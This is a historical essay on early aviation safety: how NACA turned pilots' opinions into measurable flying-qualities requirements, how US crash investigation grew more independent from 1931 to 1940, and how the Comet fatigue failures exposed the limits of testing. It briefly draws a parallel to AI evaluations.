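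The best evidence from the period came from Frederick Norton, an engineer, and Eddie Allen, a test pilot, at the Langley laboratory of the American research agency NACA. In 1921, after two years of the most extensive stability tests anyone had yet flown, they wrote in *Control in Circling Flight* that pilots generally could not tell a stable machine from an unstable one. If the forces on the controls were small, pilots were equally satisfied with either, and beginners learned as quickly on both. Norton and Allen still expected stability to make long flights less tiring, and a pilot whose control wire had broken might be able to land safely in an aeroplane that was stable with its controls free.

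Harper and Cooper (1984) explain in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation* why engineers need pilots' opinions as well as measurements. Pilots adapt to each aeroplane by moving the controls differently, so a good aeroplane and a bad one may follow almost the same flight path. Pilots notice that the bad one takes more work, but measurements of the flight path alone will not show it. (Light controls keep the work small, which may be why Norton and Allen's pilots were just as happy with an unstable aeroplane.) Measuring the aeroplane's response without a pilot covers only half of the system.

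Pilots' reports were not always useful either. One contract test pilot kept his notes from the engineers and told them only what he thought they should change. Designers meanwhile wasted a lot of work. According to *Practical Stability and Controllability of Airplanes*, another NACA report, great numbers of otherwise excellent aeroplanes ended up as "washouts" because the stick was too heavy or because they had too much stability or instability. Few aeroplanes handled well in pitch, and many of those that did were copies of earlier successes or had turned out well by accident.

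### How the pilot's job changed

After the mid-1920s, engineers stopped publishing doubts about the value of stability, and by the end of the decade textbooks called instability useless and unsafe. In a 1935 article on wind-tunnel tests for the Lockheed Electra airliner, Kelly Johnson, later one of the best-known American designers, explained that constantly correcting an unstable aeroplane tired the pilot and that taking off or landing in one was dangerous. He added that pilots flying blind, with only instruments to go by, were reassured to know that a stable aeroplane would hold its course if they let go of the controls.

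Johnson's reasons had all become more important since the war. Flights were longer, streamlined aeroplanes landed faster, and better instruments had made blind flying common. In 1925 the designer Boris Korvin-Kroukovsky could still argue that stability made little difference because pilots rarely let go of the stick, and that their hands were best kept there. Ten years later, pilots often needed their hands for other tasks, such as operating a radio.

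Air races supplied more dramatic evidence. Harper and Cooper relate that James Doolittle was about to touch down in a Gee Bee racer when he kicked the rudder and started a side-to-side swing he could not control. A burst of engine power straightened the aeroplane just in time.

Norton and Allen's findings were still sound for the flying they had studied, and their remark about long flights had become one of the main arguments for stability. The same design might therefore have suited a pilot in 1918 and been unacceptable on an airline in 1935. Vincenti's explanation is partly an inference, since he admits that no record shows exactly how pilots' experience turned into agreement among engineers. Johnson's article supports it well, and later practice is consistent with it. Designers now make some fighters unstable on purpose, for a quicker response, because automatic controls do the correcting.

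By 1935, engineers agreed that an aeroplane needed some stability but not too much, and that a transport needed more than a fighter, though they still had no figures for how much each needed.

### A trial of the requirements

Without measurable requirements, companies improved a new aeroplane's handling by trial and error, altering it in response to the test pilot's complaints until he was satisfied. In *Flying and Handling Qualities of Airplanes*, a NACA paper written after the Second World War, Phillips points out that the result depended on the test pilot's skill and that designers did not learn how to avoid the same faults next time.

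Edward Warner, an engineer advising on the specification for the DC-4, a four-engined Douglas airliner, made the first serious American attempt to write requirements. According to Soulé's *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1940), Warner asked airline pilots, company engineers and researchers what they wanted from an aeroplane and how to test for it. He then took the results to NACA and asked for help. The staff at Langley turned them into a tentative list of requirements, concentrating on qualities their instruments could measure, and wrote a flight procedure for each. Soulé warned that most of the numbers were unreliable because nobody had data on what counted as satisfactory handling.

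In the autumn of 1937 NACA tried the list of requirements on a five-seat Stinson monoplane, more to test the list than the aeroplane. Recorders measured speed, acceleration, rotation and control positions. No existing instrument could record the force the pilot applied to the controls in this cockpit, so the engineers fitted the rudder pedal with a hydraulic gauge made for car brakes and built something similar for the control wheel. When the pilot pushed or pulled the wheel, small cylinders on it transmitted the pressure to recording gauges.

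The engineers also tried filming ordinary cockpit dials, a method that companies without NACA's equipment could have used. This worked less well, partly because the film did not clearly show the thin hand of the stopwatch.

Several of the proposed requirements turned out to be wrong:

| Proposed requirement | Result with the Stinson | Soulé's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A slow pitching oscillation takes at least 40 seconds per cycle | Less than 40 seconds at all speeds up to 140 mph | Make the figure depend on speed |
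| The oscillation shrinks to one-fifth of its size in four cycles | It shrank too slowly at most speeds and grew at some | Drop the requirement |
| The pilot needs 60 to 200 pounds of force to reach 80% of the design load factor | Less than 60 pounds in every test | Set the force for a definite speed |
| Full rudder turns the nose 15 degrees within two or three seconds | Easily strong enough, but the manoeuvre was violent | Judge the rudder mainly in a steady sideslip |

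In the slow oscillation, which engineers call the phugoid, the aeroplane climbs and loses speed, then descends and regains it. Earlier tests had given a formula for the time per cycle, P = 0.262V, where P is in seconds and V is the speed in miles per hour. A cycle takes about 26 seconds at 100 miles per hour and reaches 40 seconds only at about 153. A designer could do little to change this, so the proposed 40-second minimum would have failed aeroplanes simply because they were slow.

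The phugoid oscillation did not matter much to pilots. In a NACA study of eight aeroplanes published in 1936, pilots graded each one's "stiffness" from A to D, and engineers compared the pilots' observations with measurements. They found no connection between how quickly the phugoid died away and how well pilots could fly the aeroplane. The oscillation was so slow that pilots corrected it without effort. Theorists had spent years calculating this motion, and Phillips writes that many engineers were reluctant to accept that it was unimportant.

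The Stinson also showed that measurements at the elevator alone could not always explain a pilot's impression. The cables between the control wheel and the elevator stretched under load. At one tail setting the aeroplane seemed unstable to the pilot, although the curve of elevator angle against speed had hardly changed.

The trial took about 20 hours of flying, a quarter of it spent repeating flights because the newly built force recorder had not worked properly. Soulé estimated that the next aeroplane would need only ten hours, or about two weeks in ordinary weather. At that rate, NACA could test many aeroplanes.

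### Comparing sixteen aeroplanes

Robert Gilruth led the next stage. By early 1941 NACA had tested 16 aeroplanes, from light aircraft to the Boeing XB-15, a bomber with a wingspan of about 150 feet. The Army lent most of them, and private companies later supplied others at the request of the Civil Aeronautics Board. An experienced pilot flew the same manoeuvres in each while instruments recorded the movements of the aeroplane and its controls. The engineers then compared the records with the pilots' opinions.

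Researchers needed a wide range of aeroplanes to find out which measurements mattered to pilots, because any of a hundred measurements might explain why a pilot likes a particular aeroplane. But if pilots dislike every aeroplane below a certain value of one measurement, whatever the aeroplane's size and purpose, that measurement probably describes something they care about.

Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* sets out the results under 17 headings, nearly all of which include reasons. NACA first issued the paper as a confidential report in April 1941 and later as Report 755, dated 1943, though a library catalogue gives 1947 as the year of publication. Two of its requirements show how the engineers turned pilots' opinions into numbers.

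### How hard the pilot must pull

When a pilot pulls back on the stick in a turn, the load factor rises. The stick force per g is the extra pull needed to raise it by 1. If a pilot has to pull with 10 pounds of force to raise the load factor from 1 to 3, the stick force is 5 pounds per g. Phillips notes that this figure stays about the same at different speeds on conventional aeroplanes, which makes it convenient for a specification.

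Gilruth set the upper limit at 50 pounds per g for transports and heavy bombers and 6 pounds per g for lighter types. Pilots found fighters heavy above 6 pounds per g, but they did not find 50 excessive in a bomber, which does not have to manoeuvre continuously.

He also required a steady pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the allowable load factor in any aeroplane, so that a pilot could not overload the structure without noticing. A fighter with an allowable load factor of 9 is already at 1 g in level flight, so the 30 pounds is spread over the remaining 8 g, which gives a minimum of 3.75 pounds per g. The fighter's designer therefore had to stay between about 4 and 6 pounds per g. At 3 pounds per g, the aeroplane would fail because a pull of only 24 pounds would reach the limit. A transport with an allowable load factor of 2.5 has only 1.5 g above level flight, so it would need at least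 20 pounds per g.

Whether an aeroplane meets the requirements can depend on how it is loaded. Phillips explains that the stick force per g falls as the centre of gravity moves back, so heavy baggage in the tail makes the stick lighter. If the force becomes negative, the aeroplane will pitch up or down more and more sharply when the pilot lets go of the stick. Gilruth's requirements applied to every permitted position of the centre of gravity, and a designer who could not meet them over the whole range might have to narrow the range.

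### How fast the aeroplane must roll

In *Lateral Control Required for Satisfactory Flying Qualities* (1941), Gilruth and a colleague, W. N. Turner, found that pilots' opinions of how well an aeroplane rolled matched the angle of the corkscrew path each wing tip follows through the air during a roll, rather than the rate of roll in degrees per second. Degrees per second is a poor way to compare aeroplanes of different sizes, because a large bomber cannot roll as fast as a fighter and does not need to.

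If an aeroplane rolls at p radians per second and has a wingspan of b feet, each wing tip moves around its corkscrew path at p × b/2 feet per second. Dividing this by the aeroplane's forward speed, V feet per second, gives the angle of the path in radians, pb/2V. Pilots were dissatisfied with every aeroplane that could not reach 0.07, or about 4 degrees, so Gilruth made that the minimum for all types. The pilot had to be able to reach it using the ailerons (the hinged surfaces near the wing tips) with the rudder fixed. At any speed up to 80% of the maximum in level flight, this could take no more than 30 pounds of force on a stick or 80 pounds at the rim of a wheel.

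Flying's *There’s Something Essential in the Bank* gives published figures for some wartime fighters. The P-47 rolled at 71 degrees per second at 250 knots. That is 1.24 radians per second at a speed of 422 feet per second, and the P-47's wingspan was about 40.8 feet, so:

pb/2V = (1.24 × 40.8) ÷ (2 × 422) = 0.060

The P-47 therefore fails at that speed, where it would have needed to roll at about 83 degrees per second to pass. The P-51B had a wingspan of about 37 feet and rolled at 98 degrees per second at 260 knots. That gives 0.072, a narrow pass if its pilot needed no more than 30 pounds of force on the stick. A bomber with a wingspan of 150 feet, flying at 150 knots, could pass by rolling at only 14 degrees per second.

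*Flying* says that NACA set a higher minimum of 0.09 for fighters, which the P-51B would also have failed to meet. Gilruth's report has no such figure, and he and Turner describe 0.07 as the minimum regardless of an airplane's size or category.

### Requirements for the aeroplanes and pilots of 1941

Gilruth based some of his limits on pilots' strength. The force needed to land could not exceed 50 pounds on a wheel or 35 on a stick, which was 80% of what a pilot could apply with one hand. He based other limits on what existing aeroplanes could do. At low speed, he allowed the ailerons to make an aeroplane slip sideways by up to 20 degrees. He found this surprisingly high, but did not set a stricter limit because so many satisfactory aeroplanes came close to it.

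He wanted the requirements to be as demanding as the design methods of 1941 allowed, and he expected to revise them as engineers learned more. He included one requirement with future designs in mind, that an aeroplane bank in the normal direction during a sideslip. Every aeroplane that NACA had tested already did this, but wind-tunnel tests suggested that some future designs might not.

A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Gilruth required that the warning of a stall be unmistakable, for instance through shaking or a marked increase in the pull on the stick, but he did not set a number for it.

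Gilruth's most debatable decision was not to require spiral stability. If the pilot leaves the controls alone, most aeroplanes slowly drift into a turn that tightens into a descending spiral. Gilruth argued that this did not affect a pilot's ability to fly well, and that designing against it would worsen more important qualities. That is reasonable for a pilot who can see the horizon or is good at flying on instruments. A less skilled pilot in cloud may not notice the turn until the aeroplane is diving, and many have died that way. A requirement might not have saved them, because friction in the controls can hold even a spirally stable aeroplane in a turn. But the case shows the risk of basing a standard on what expert pilots find easy.

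### Vincenti's account of the 25 years

The US Navy issued its first comprehensive specification for flying qualities in 1942, and the Army Air Force followed in 1943. NACA continued testing and had covered about 75 aeroplanes by the time Phillips wrote his paper. He considered it fairly certain that an aeroplane that met the requirements would be safe and pleasant to fly. British researchers did similar work, and Germany attempted it, but both tested far fewer aeroplanes.

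Vincenti (1990), in *What engineers know and how they know it*, dates the American effort from 1918 to 1943. *Epistemology In Engineering Learning* (2013), a blog post about the book, reproduces his list of seven elements in the process:

1. Engineers and pilots got to know the aeroplane and recognised that there was a problem.
2. Theorists identified the basic variables and proposed criteria.
3. Engineers and pilots developed instruments and flying techniques for measurements in the air.
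4. Pilots gradually formed clearer opinions about what they wanted.
5. Researchers combined the theory, the instruments and the opinions into a practical programme.
6. They measured a wide range of aeroplanes.
7. They compared the measurements with pilots' opinions and wrote general specifications.

Vincenti calls these elements interactive, and several went on at the same time. He says designers, research aerodynamicists, pilots and specialists in flight instruments all had to take part. The Stinson trial shows why no group could have done the work alone. The oscillation that theorists focused on hardly mattered to pilots, and designers could do little with a pilot's complaint about a heavy stick until someone had built a gauge to measure the force.

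The first four elements took most of the 25 years. Only about three and a half years passed between the Stinson trial and Gilruth's confidential report. A similar effort for AI evaluations, or anything else, might take about that long if good instruments and experienced users already exist. Writing a specification sooner would not necessarily have helped the aviation engineers, though. If NACA had written one in 1921, its best evidence would have been Norton and Allen's, and the rules would probably have allowed unstable airliners.

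## Crashes and independent investigation, 1931 to 1940

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the US Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch to promote flying and to publish the causes of crashes, and the Branch found it hard to do both. Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, writes that William MacCracken, the Branch's first head, began by releasing detailed reports on individual accidents. Pilots, manufacturers and operators protested, and the Branch switched to publishing statistics twice a year.

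The Branch's investigators still studied each crash. They assigned a percentage to every contributing cause, so an accident might count as 60% pilot error and 40% weather. The Branch published only the combined figures. According to those for late 1929, reported in TIME magazine, somebody who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled airlines might expect to die in a crash in the 106th year. Travellers could learn from the published figures how dangerous airlines were on average, but not which aeroplanes had crashed or why.

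### The argument over secrecy

The Branch had serious reasons for keeping its findings private. Pilots and mechanics spoke more freely if nobody could use their words in a lawsuit. MacCracken argued that a subpoena could force a witness to state facts, but that investigators also needed the witness's opinions. He thought investigators might record a cause as unknown rather than publicly blame a dead pilot. Senator Hiram Bingham, who had helped write the 1926 Act, described a fatal crash that nobody could explain until a friend of the pilot admitted in confidence that the two had been drinking.

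Secret investigations could also lead to improvements. Clarence Young, MacCracken's successor, gave two examples. After an airliner hit a mountain in New Mexico in September 1929, the airline changed its route. After a crash in California in January 1930 killed 16 people, pilots carrying passengers had to land if the weather forced them below 500 feet.

But the Secretary of Commerce admitted to a Senate committee that he had told airlines the causes of their accidents, and a senator asked why he had not told the families of the dead. The same month, an airliner crashed near Fairfax Airport in Kansas City, and the company's employees destroyed the wreckage and threatened photographers. A Commerce Department inspector had given them permission to dismantle the wreckage. "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," he explained, adding that wreckage lying around made a bad impression.

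Congress had already solved much of this problem for railways. The Interstate Commerce Commission published the causes of train crashes, and the law barred the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Bingham came to support a similar rule for aviation, along with powers to summon witnesses, but the Senate passed over his bill in June 1930. In August, Young told a convention that the Branch's position was "rapidly becoming untenable" and that it needed legislation.

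### The crash that killed Knute Rockne

On 1 March 1931, the trade magazine Aviation Week (1931) said that the airlines' 1930 record had removed any reason to be apologetic about safety. On 31 March, a Fokker F-10A belonging to Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) left Kansas City for Los Angeles. About 90 minutes later, a witness near Bazaar, Kansas, saw it dive out of low cloud towards the ground, and then saw part of a wing floating down. All eight people on board died, including Knute Rockne, the University of Notre Dame's football coach and a national celebrity.

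Reporters wanted an explanation at once, and on 3 April the Branch gave them a provisional one. It said that ice had come off the hub of the right propeller and snapped a blade, and that vibration from the unbalanced propeller had torn it off the engine and torn the wing off the aeroplane. The main evidence was that the propeller was missing when investigators dug up the engine, but they then found the propeller deeper in the same hole.

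On 8 April the Branch announced a different cause. It said ice had disabled the instruments, so the pilot had lost his bearings in the cloud, fallen into a steep dive and broken the wing by pulling out too sharply. The New York Times called this the first time the department had published its inspectors' findings, although MacCracken's office had done so in its early days. The first statement had been a guess based on a missing part, and a few more days of digging would have prevented it. According to the Rockne Society's *90 Years Later*, the investigators had also lost evidence because nobody secured the site for hours and souvenir hunters gathered there.

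Attention then moved from the pilot to the wing, which was made of plywood and glue. Later accounts disagree about what was wrong with it. Fokker History's *The plane crash with Knut Rockne and the consequences for Fokker* attributes the crash to delamination, in which the glued layers come apart. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Fokker F10A in Bazaar* suggests that the cause was flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can grow until the wing breaks. The Aviation Safety Network writes that the government never published a probable cause, which suggests it did not regard the statement of 8 April as final. The government did order counterweights for the ailerons of every F-10A, a standard remedy for flutter. Both explanations may be right, because failing glue makes a wing less stiff, which lowers the speed at which it flutters.

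The F-10A was the first type the department officially grounded, according to WW2DB's *31 Mar 1931*. By late June, 20 of the 36 grounded aeroplanes were flying again, and five more followed.

### What the certificate had not covered

The F-10 was a certified design, but the stress analysis required under the 1927 procedure assumed that the joints were sound. An analysis that was correct for a new wing could be wrong for the same wing after damp had weakened the glue. The required flights were also too gentle to provoke flutter. The designer, the government engineer and the test pilot could therefore all have done their jobs properly and still approved an aeroplane that would become dangerous.

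Inspectors could find this kind of damage only by examining aeroplanes in service, and the F-10's plywood skin made that difficult because it hid the joints. The encyclopaedia entry *Fokker F 10* says that the government let the type fly again on condition that inspections became more frequent and rigorous. A yearly licence inspection might come too late for a fault that develops within months.

A mechanic may have noticed the fault in Rockne's aeroplane. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a former TWA mechanic claimed 55 years later that he had found loose wing panels a few days before the crash. Notre Dame Magazine's *Mob Bombs Rockne Plane* reports that the mechanic, E. C. Long, refused to approve the aeroplane for flight and that a supervisor overruled him. It also says Long told this to the government's investigators, which is hard to reconcile with his having kept silent for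 55 years. The article uses the story to argue that a bomb destroyed the aeroplane. The evidence is too weak to settle what happened, but it raises the possibility that an airline will fly an aeroplane after an inspector finds a fault, and no design approval can exclude that.

On 19 June 1934, Congress allowed the Commerce Department to summon witnesses and publish its findings on individual accidents, and barred the use of those findings as evidence in lawsuits. Bingham had proposed something close to this four years earlier. The change dealt with the fear of lawsuits, but the department still investigated accidents in which its own work might have played a part.

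### The crash that killed Bronson Cutting

At about 3:30 a.m. on 6 May 1935, a TWA Douglas DC-2 flying from Los Angeles to Newark crashed near Atlanta, Missouri. Five of the 13 people on board died, including both pilots and Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico, and the other eight suffered serious injuries.

The investigators used their new powers. The *Report of the Accident Board* (1935), from the Bureau of Air Commerce (formerly the Aeronautics Branch), describes how two officials inspected the site and then held public hearings over six days, at which 59 witnesses gave 907 pages of testimony. The officials established that the Bureau had inspected the aeroplane three months earlier, that it had no record of the pilot's medical examination due in February, and that the co-pilot lacked the rating for scheduled airline work.

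The Bureau blamed the US Weather Bureau for failing to predict dangerous weather, and the pilot and TWA's ground staff for mistakes, according to an FAA chronology reproduced by Aireform. It did not blame itself, though it ran the radio beams that guided pilots at night and in cloud. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland of New York began to ask whether the beams had worked.

Jack Frye, TWA's president, told the committee that the Kansas City beam had been off while the aeroplane was flying through fog overhead, and that the accident might not have happened had it been on. TIME's *Transport* reports that he also accused the Bureau of changing its equipment without informing the airlines. The committee cleared the government employee who maintained the airway equipment at Kirksville, near the crash. Its preliminary report, *Safety in the air* (Senate Commerce Committee, 1936), nevertheless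 blamed the crash on faulty navigation aids and criticised the Bureau on other grounds.

Neither side was neutral. Frye's company faced blame if the Bureau was right, and the senators had lost a colleague. TIME reported that the Bureau answered the committee with a survey in which more than 1,000 transport pilots expressed confidence in the Bureau, but those pilots needed its licence to work.

The Bureau's findings could have been correct, since pilots do make mistakes and weather forecasts were poor. But if the beam had failed, the Bureau would have had to announce that it had contributed to a senator's death. The public could not tell whether a finding of pilot error was honest or self-protective, so even a sound report could not end the argument. Public hearings helped, because outsiders could check the testimony, but the Bureau still chose which questions to pursue and how to weigh the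 answers.

The dispute grew worse after five crashes in about a month in the winter of 1936–37. Rescuers said one injured pilot mumbled that he had heard three or four voices on the radio and could not make out any of them. Copeland blamed the Bureau for all the recent crashes, according to TIME. Yet under rules the Department of Commerce (1938) issued the following year, the Secretary of Commerce still appointed the board that investigated accidents.

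### The Air Safety Board

In the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*, Congress took aviation away from the Commerce Department and divided the work. A new Civil Aeronautics Authority wrote the safety rules and issued certificates, an Administrator ran the airways, and a three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents. The President appointed the Board's members with the Senate's consent, for terms that would eventually last six years. One member had to be an active airline pilot with at least 3,000 hours of scheduled flying, and none could own shares in an aviation business.

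For each accident, the Board had to report the facts and the probable cause, and recommend ways to prevent another. It decided how to publish its reports, and nobody could use them in a suit for damages. It also controlled the wreckage, so a company could no longer get a friendly inspector's permission to remove evidence.

The Board was part of the Authority, but the Act required it to work independently and barred its members from taking on duties elsewhere in the agency. It could not issue a rule or ground an aeroplane, so it had to persuade someone else to act on its findings, whereas an investigator who is also the regulator can act at once. The advantage was that the Board's members had no reason to defend the rules or radio beams, because they were not responsible for them. They still needed the Authority's approval for special studies and for regulations on how people reported accidents.

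Most of the Board's work had little to do with airliners. In December 1939 it reported on 203 accidents, only eight of which involved airline equipment, according to the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Restricted Seaplane Landing Area Established in San Francisco Bay* (1940). It made two recommendations that month, both after nonfatal accidents. In one, a pilot was starting an engine by hand when the propeller kicked back and struck him. Investigators found that the type of magneto fitted, which supplied the starting spark, had not been grounded out, and the Board recommended a mechanical change. Lessons of this kind could be learned without a senator's death, as long as minor accidents were reported and somebody had time to read the reports.

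The Board lasted less than two years. President Roosevelt's reorganisation abolished it on 30 June 1940 and split the Authority into a Civil Aeronautics Administration, which certified aircraft and ran the airways, and a Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents. Investigators were therefore still separate from the people who ran the airways, but they now worked for the agency that wrote the rules. A law of January 1975 restored a fully independent board. In it, the U.S. Congress (1975) declared that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

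### Did flying become safer?

The Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) gives government figures for deaths per million plane-miles on domestic airlines. TIME's *Science* (1940) gives passenger-miles per passenger death for 1933 to 1939. One aeroplane carrying ten passengers for 100 miles counts as 100 plane-miles but 1,000 passenger-miles.

| Year | Fatal accidents | Deaths | Deaths per million plane-miles | Million passenger-miles per passenger death |
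|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | – |
| 1928 | 11 | 23 | 2.21 | – |
| 1929 | 21 | 36 | 1.61 | – |
| 1930 | 9 | 33 | 1.03 | – |
| 1931 | 13 | 38 | 0.89 | – |
| 1932 | 16 | 36 | 0.79 | – |
| 1933 | 9 | 28 | 0.57 | 22 |
| 1934 | 8 | 29 | 0.71 | 11 |
| 1935 | 8 | 29 | 0.52 | 21 |
| 1936 | 8 | 61 | 0.96 | 10 |
| 1937 | 5 | 52 | 0.79 | 12 |
| 1938 | 5 | 35 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 1939 | 2 | 12 | 0.15 | 82 |
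| 1940 | 3 | 45 | 0.41 | – |

Deaths per plane-mile fell by about 80% between 1928 and 1940. The rate of fatal accidents fell much further, from one per about 0.95 million miles flown by airlines to one per 36 million, but the average number of people killed in each rose from two to 15 as aeroplanes got bigger.

The low fatality rate in 1939 is weak evidence that the Air Safety Board made flying safer. That year was the Board's only full calendar year and by far the safest of the period, but the airlines had only two fatal accidents, and one more crash that killed 20 people would have raised the rate from 0.15 to about 0.39, close to the figure for 1940. The 1934 law on publishing the causes of crashes had no obvious effect. Most of the improvement came before 1933, while the Branch was still keeping most of its findings secret, and the rate then moved up and down for five years.

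People at the time had other explanations. In 1930 a New York stockbroking firm, quoted in Papers Past's *Aeroplane Flying*, credited better design, instruments, airports and pilot training. TIME gave much the same list for 1939, adding supervision and operating rules. The Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aviation in 1939* (1940) reports that a large programme to modernise the airways finished in July 1939. Some of these improvements were responses to crashes. TIME reported that after the bad winter of 1936–37, an industry conference called by the Commerce Department asked for radio direction finders, better training in blind flying, and beams that could carry weather reports without interrupting the navigation signal.

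Private flying offers a rough comparison, because airline rules and radio beams affected private pilots less. Their death rate was much higher, but it also fell by 80%, from 6.0 per million plane-miles in 1928 to 1.2 in 1940. This suggests that much of the airlines' improvement came from things both groups shared, such as better aeroplanes and engines. Both groups also had certificates and accident investigations, so the comparison cannot rule those out as causes.

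## The Comet failures and the limits of testing, 1949 to the 1980s

The crash that killed Knute Rockne in 1931 suggested that a wooden wing could be sound when the government approved it and dangerous a few years later. Metal also weakens with use. A load that a metal part can easily bear once may crack it after thousands of repetitions, a process called fatigue. In 1954 fatigue destroyed at least one de Havilland Comet, and probably two. The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers, and its maker had designed the cabin to exceed every country's strength requirements.

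### The tests on the Comet's cabin

The Comet first flew on 27 July 1949. It had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, to make its jet engines economical. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the cabin held air at up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) above the pressure outside, about 50% more than usual. Every flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and then relaxed it.

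British rules required a cabin to bear one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed for two and a half times the working pressure and tested two sections of cabin to twice the working pressure. Although this test measured strength rather than endurance, the company and the Air Registration Board both believed that a cabin that survived it undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

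By 1951, early failures in the wings of other aircraft had persuaded designers to test wings by loading them repeatedly. They did not realise that cabins might need the same testing until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers. In 1953 de Havilland took the front test section, which it had already pressurised about 2,000 times, and applied the working pressure about 16,000 more times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company expected each to make about 10,000 in its life, so 18,000 cycles seemed to leave an ample margin.

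### The losses of 1954

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba while climbing out of Rome, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board considered every cause it could think of and decided that fire was the most likely. Engineers made many modifications, which the Board's chairman said covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* points out that none of the modifications dealt with fatigue in the cabin.

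Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, G-ALYY, crashed into the sea near Naples, also after leaving Rome, and killed 21 people. The government then withdrew the certificates of all Comets.

Engineers had tested G-ALYY's cabin to 11 psi, a third above its working pressure, on 15 February and returned the aircraft to service. The test showed that the cabin could hold that pressure, but not how many more flights it would survive.

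### The water tank at Farnborough

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, successor to the factory that had loaded the B.E.1's wings in 1911, took over the investigation. Its director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin by loading it repeatedly. His staff put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank, filled the tank and the cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. A cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb, but water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits without much violence and leaves evidence of where the crack began.

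In each cycle, which represented one flight, the engineers pressurised the cabin once and bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 cycles, they also raised the pressure to 11 psi. G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test, and it lasted another 1,830 cycles, 3,060 in all. The cabin then split from the corner of an escape hatch. Algae had stained part of the broken edge, so water must have been getting into the crack for several cycles before the skin gave way.

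The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. The Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* reports that the Board's lawyer asked Percy Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, whether the tank test alone would have led him to expect a failure so early. Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at about a third of the life of G-ALYU, the aircraft tested in the tank. Walker testified that highly stressed structures built to the same drawings can differ in life by at least nine to one, and these three differed by little more than three to one. Because lives can vary this much, one test could not show whether G-ALYU was typical.

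The wreckage provided better evidence. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof containing two windows for radio aerials, and experts found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of one window. Marks on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst first. The court concluded that fatigue had caused the Elba accident. Nobody could salvage the Naples aircraft. The minister told Parliament that the court could therefore give no positive answer about that accident (Hansard, 1955), although the same explanation seemed to fit.

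### Why the earlier test had misled

Strain gauges on G-ALYU indicated a stress of about 43,000 psi at the edge of a window under the working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. Fatigue cracks start where the stress is highest, so the average was a poor guide to how long the cabin would last.

The company's repeated-loading test should have revealed the problem anyway, but engineers had already pressurized the test section twice to double its working pressure. If stress had risen in proportion to pressure, it would have reached 86,000 psi at the window edge, well above the roughly 65,000 psi at which the metal broke. Instead, the metal at the corner stretched permanently without breaking, and the skin around it took more of the load. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed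 the stretched metal.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can help. If the metal at the corner stretches freely once the stress reaches 60,000 psi, the stress at double pressure stops there. Releasing the pressure lowers the stress by 86,000 psi, twice the 43,000 psi that working pressure adds, and leaves the corner in compression at 26,000 psi. When working pressure is applied again, the stress peaks at only 17,000 psi. In a cabin that has never been overloaded, it reaches 43,000 psi on every flight.

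G-ALYU had never held more than one and a third times its working pressure. De Havilland's strength test had loaded the test specimen more heavily, which gave it a longer life than the aircraft it represented. The company's chief structural engineer knew that overloading might have this effect, but thought the large number of test cycles more than made up for it. The court considered his judgement reasonable for 1953 and described the overload as at least a partial explanation for the difference in life.

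The specimen was also unrepresentative because it was only part of a cabin. A stiff bulkhead had to close the open end, and it was close enough to the critical windows to change the stress around them.

The tank test was also less severe than real flying, because it left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. Walker thought 3,060 cycles in the tank might equal about 2,500 flights. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a later test on another Comet that left out the wing loads as well. That cabin lasted about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU before its first failure. The paper concludes that simplified loading probably makes a structure seem to last longer than it does. Each test used only one aircraft, so ordinary variation between aircraft could explain the difference, but a crack in G-ALYU also grew about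 four times as fast as one in the later test.

### Two test airframes and fail-safe structures

The Air Registration Board decided to require at least two airframes of certain new types for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. With separate airframes, a strength test could no longer lengthen the life of the fatigue specimen. De Havilland planned a thicker skin and stronger windows for later Comets.

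Regulators also needed to allow for variation between aircraft. Ebner reports that in July 1957 the American civil authorities proposed dividing the average life in tests by 6 if engineers had tested one specimen, by 4.5 for three and by 3.5 for six. Dividing G-ALYU's 3,060 cycles by 6 would have retired Comets after 510 flights, before either aircraft was lost. But de Havilland's 18,000 cycles would have permitted 3,000 flights, which neither aircraft had reached when it was lost. The factor allows for differences between similar structures, but not for a test specimen that differs from the aircraft in some important way.

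American designers were meanwhile adopting a second approach. They assumed that fatigue would eventually break one main part, and made the rest of the structure strong enough to hold without it. This "fail-safe" structure had to withstand an ultimate load factor of 2 at cruising speed, and gusts two-thirds as fast as those an undamaged aircraft had to withstand. Designers added 15% to the loads to account for the shock of the break.

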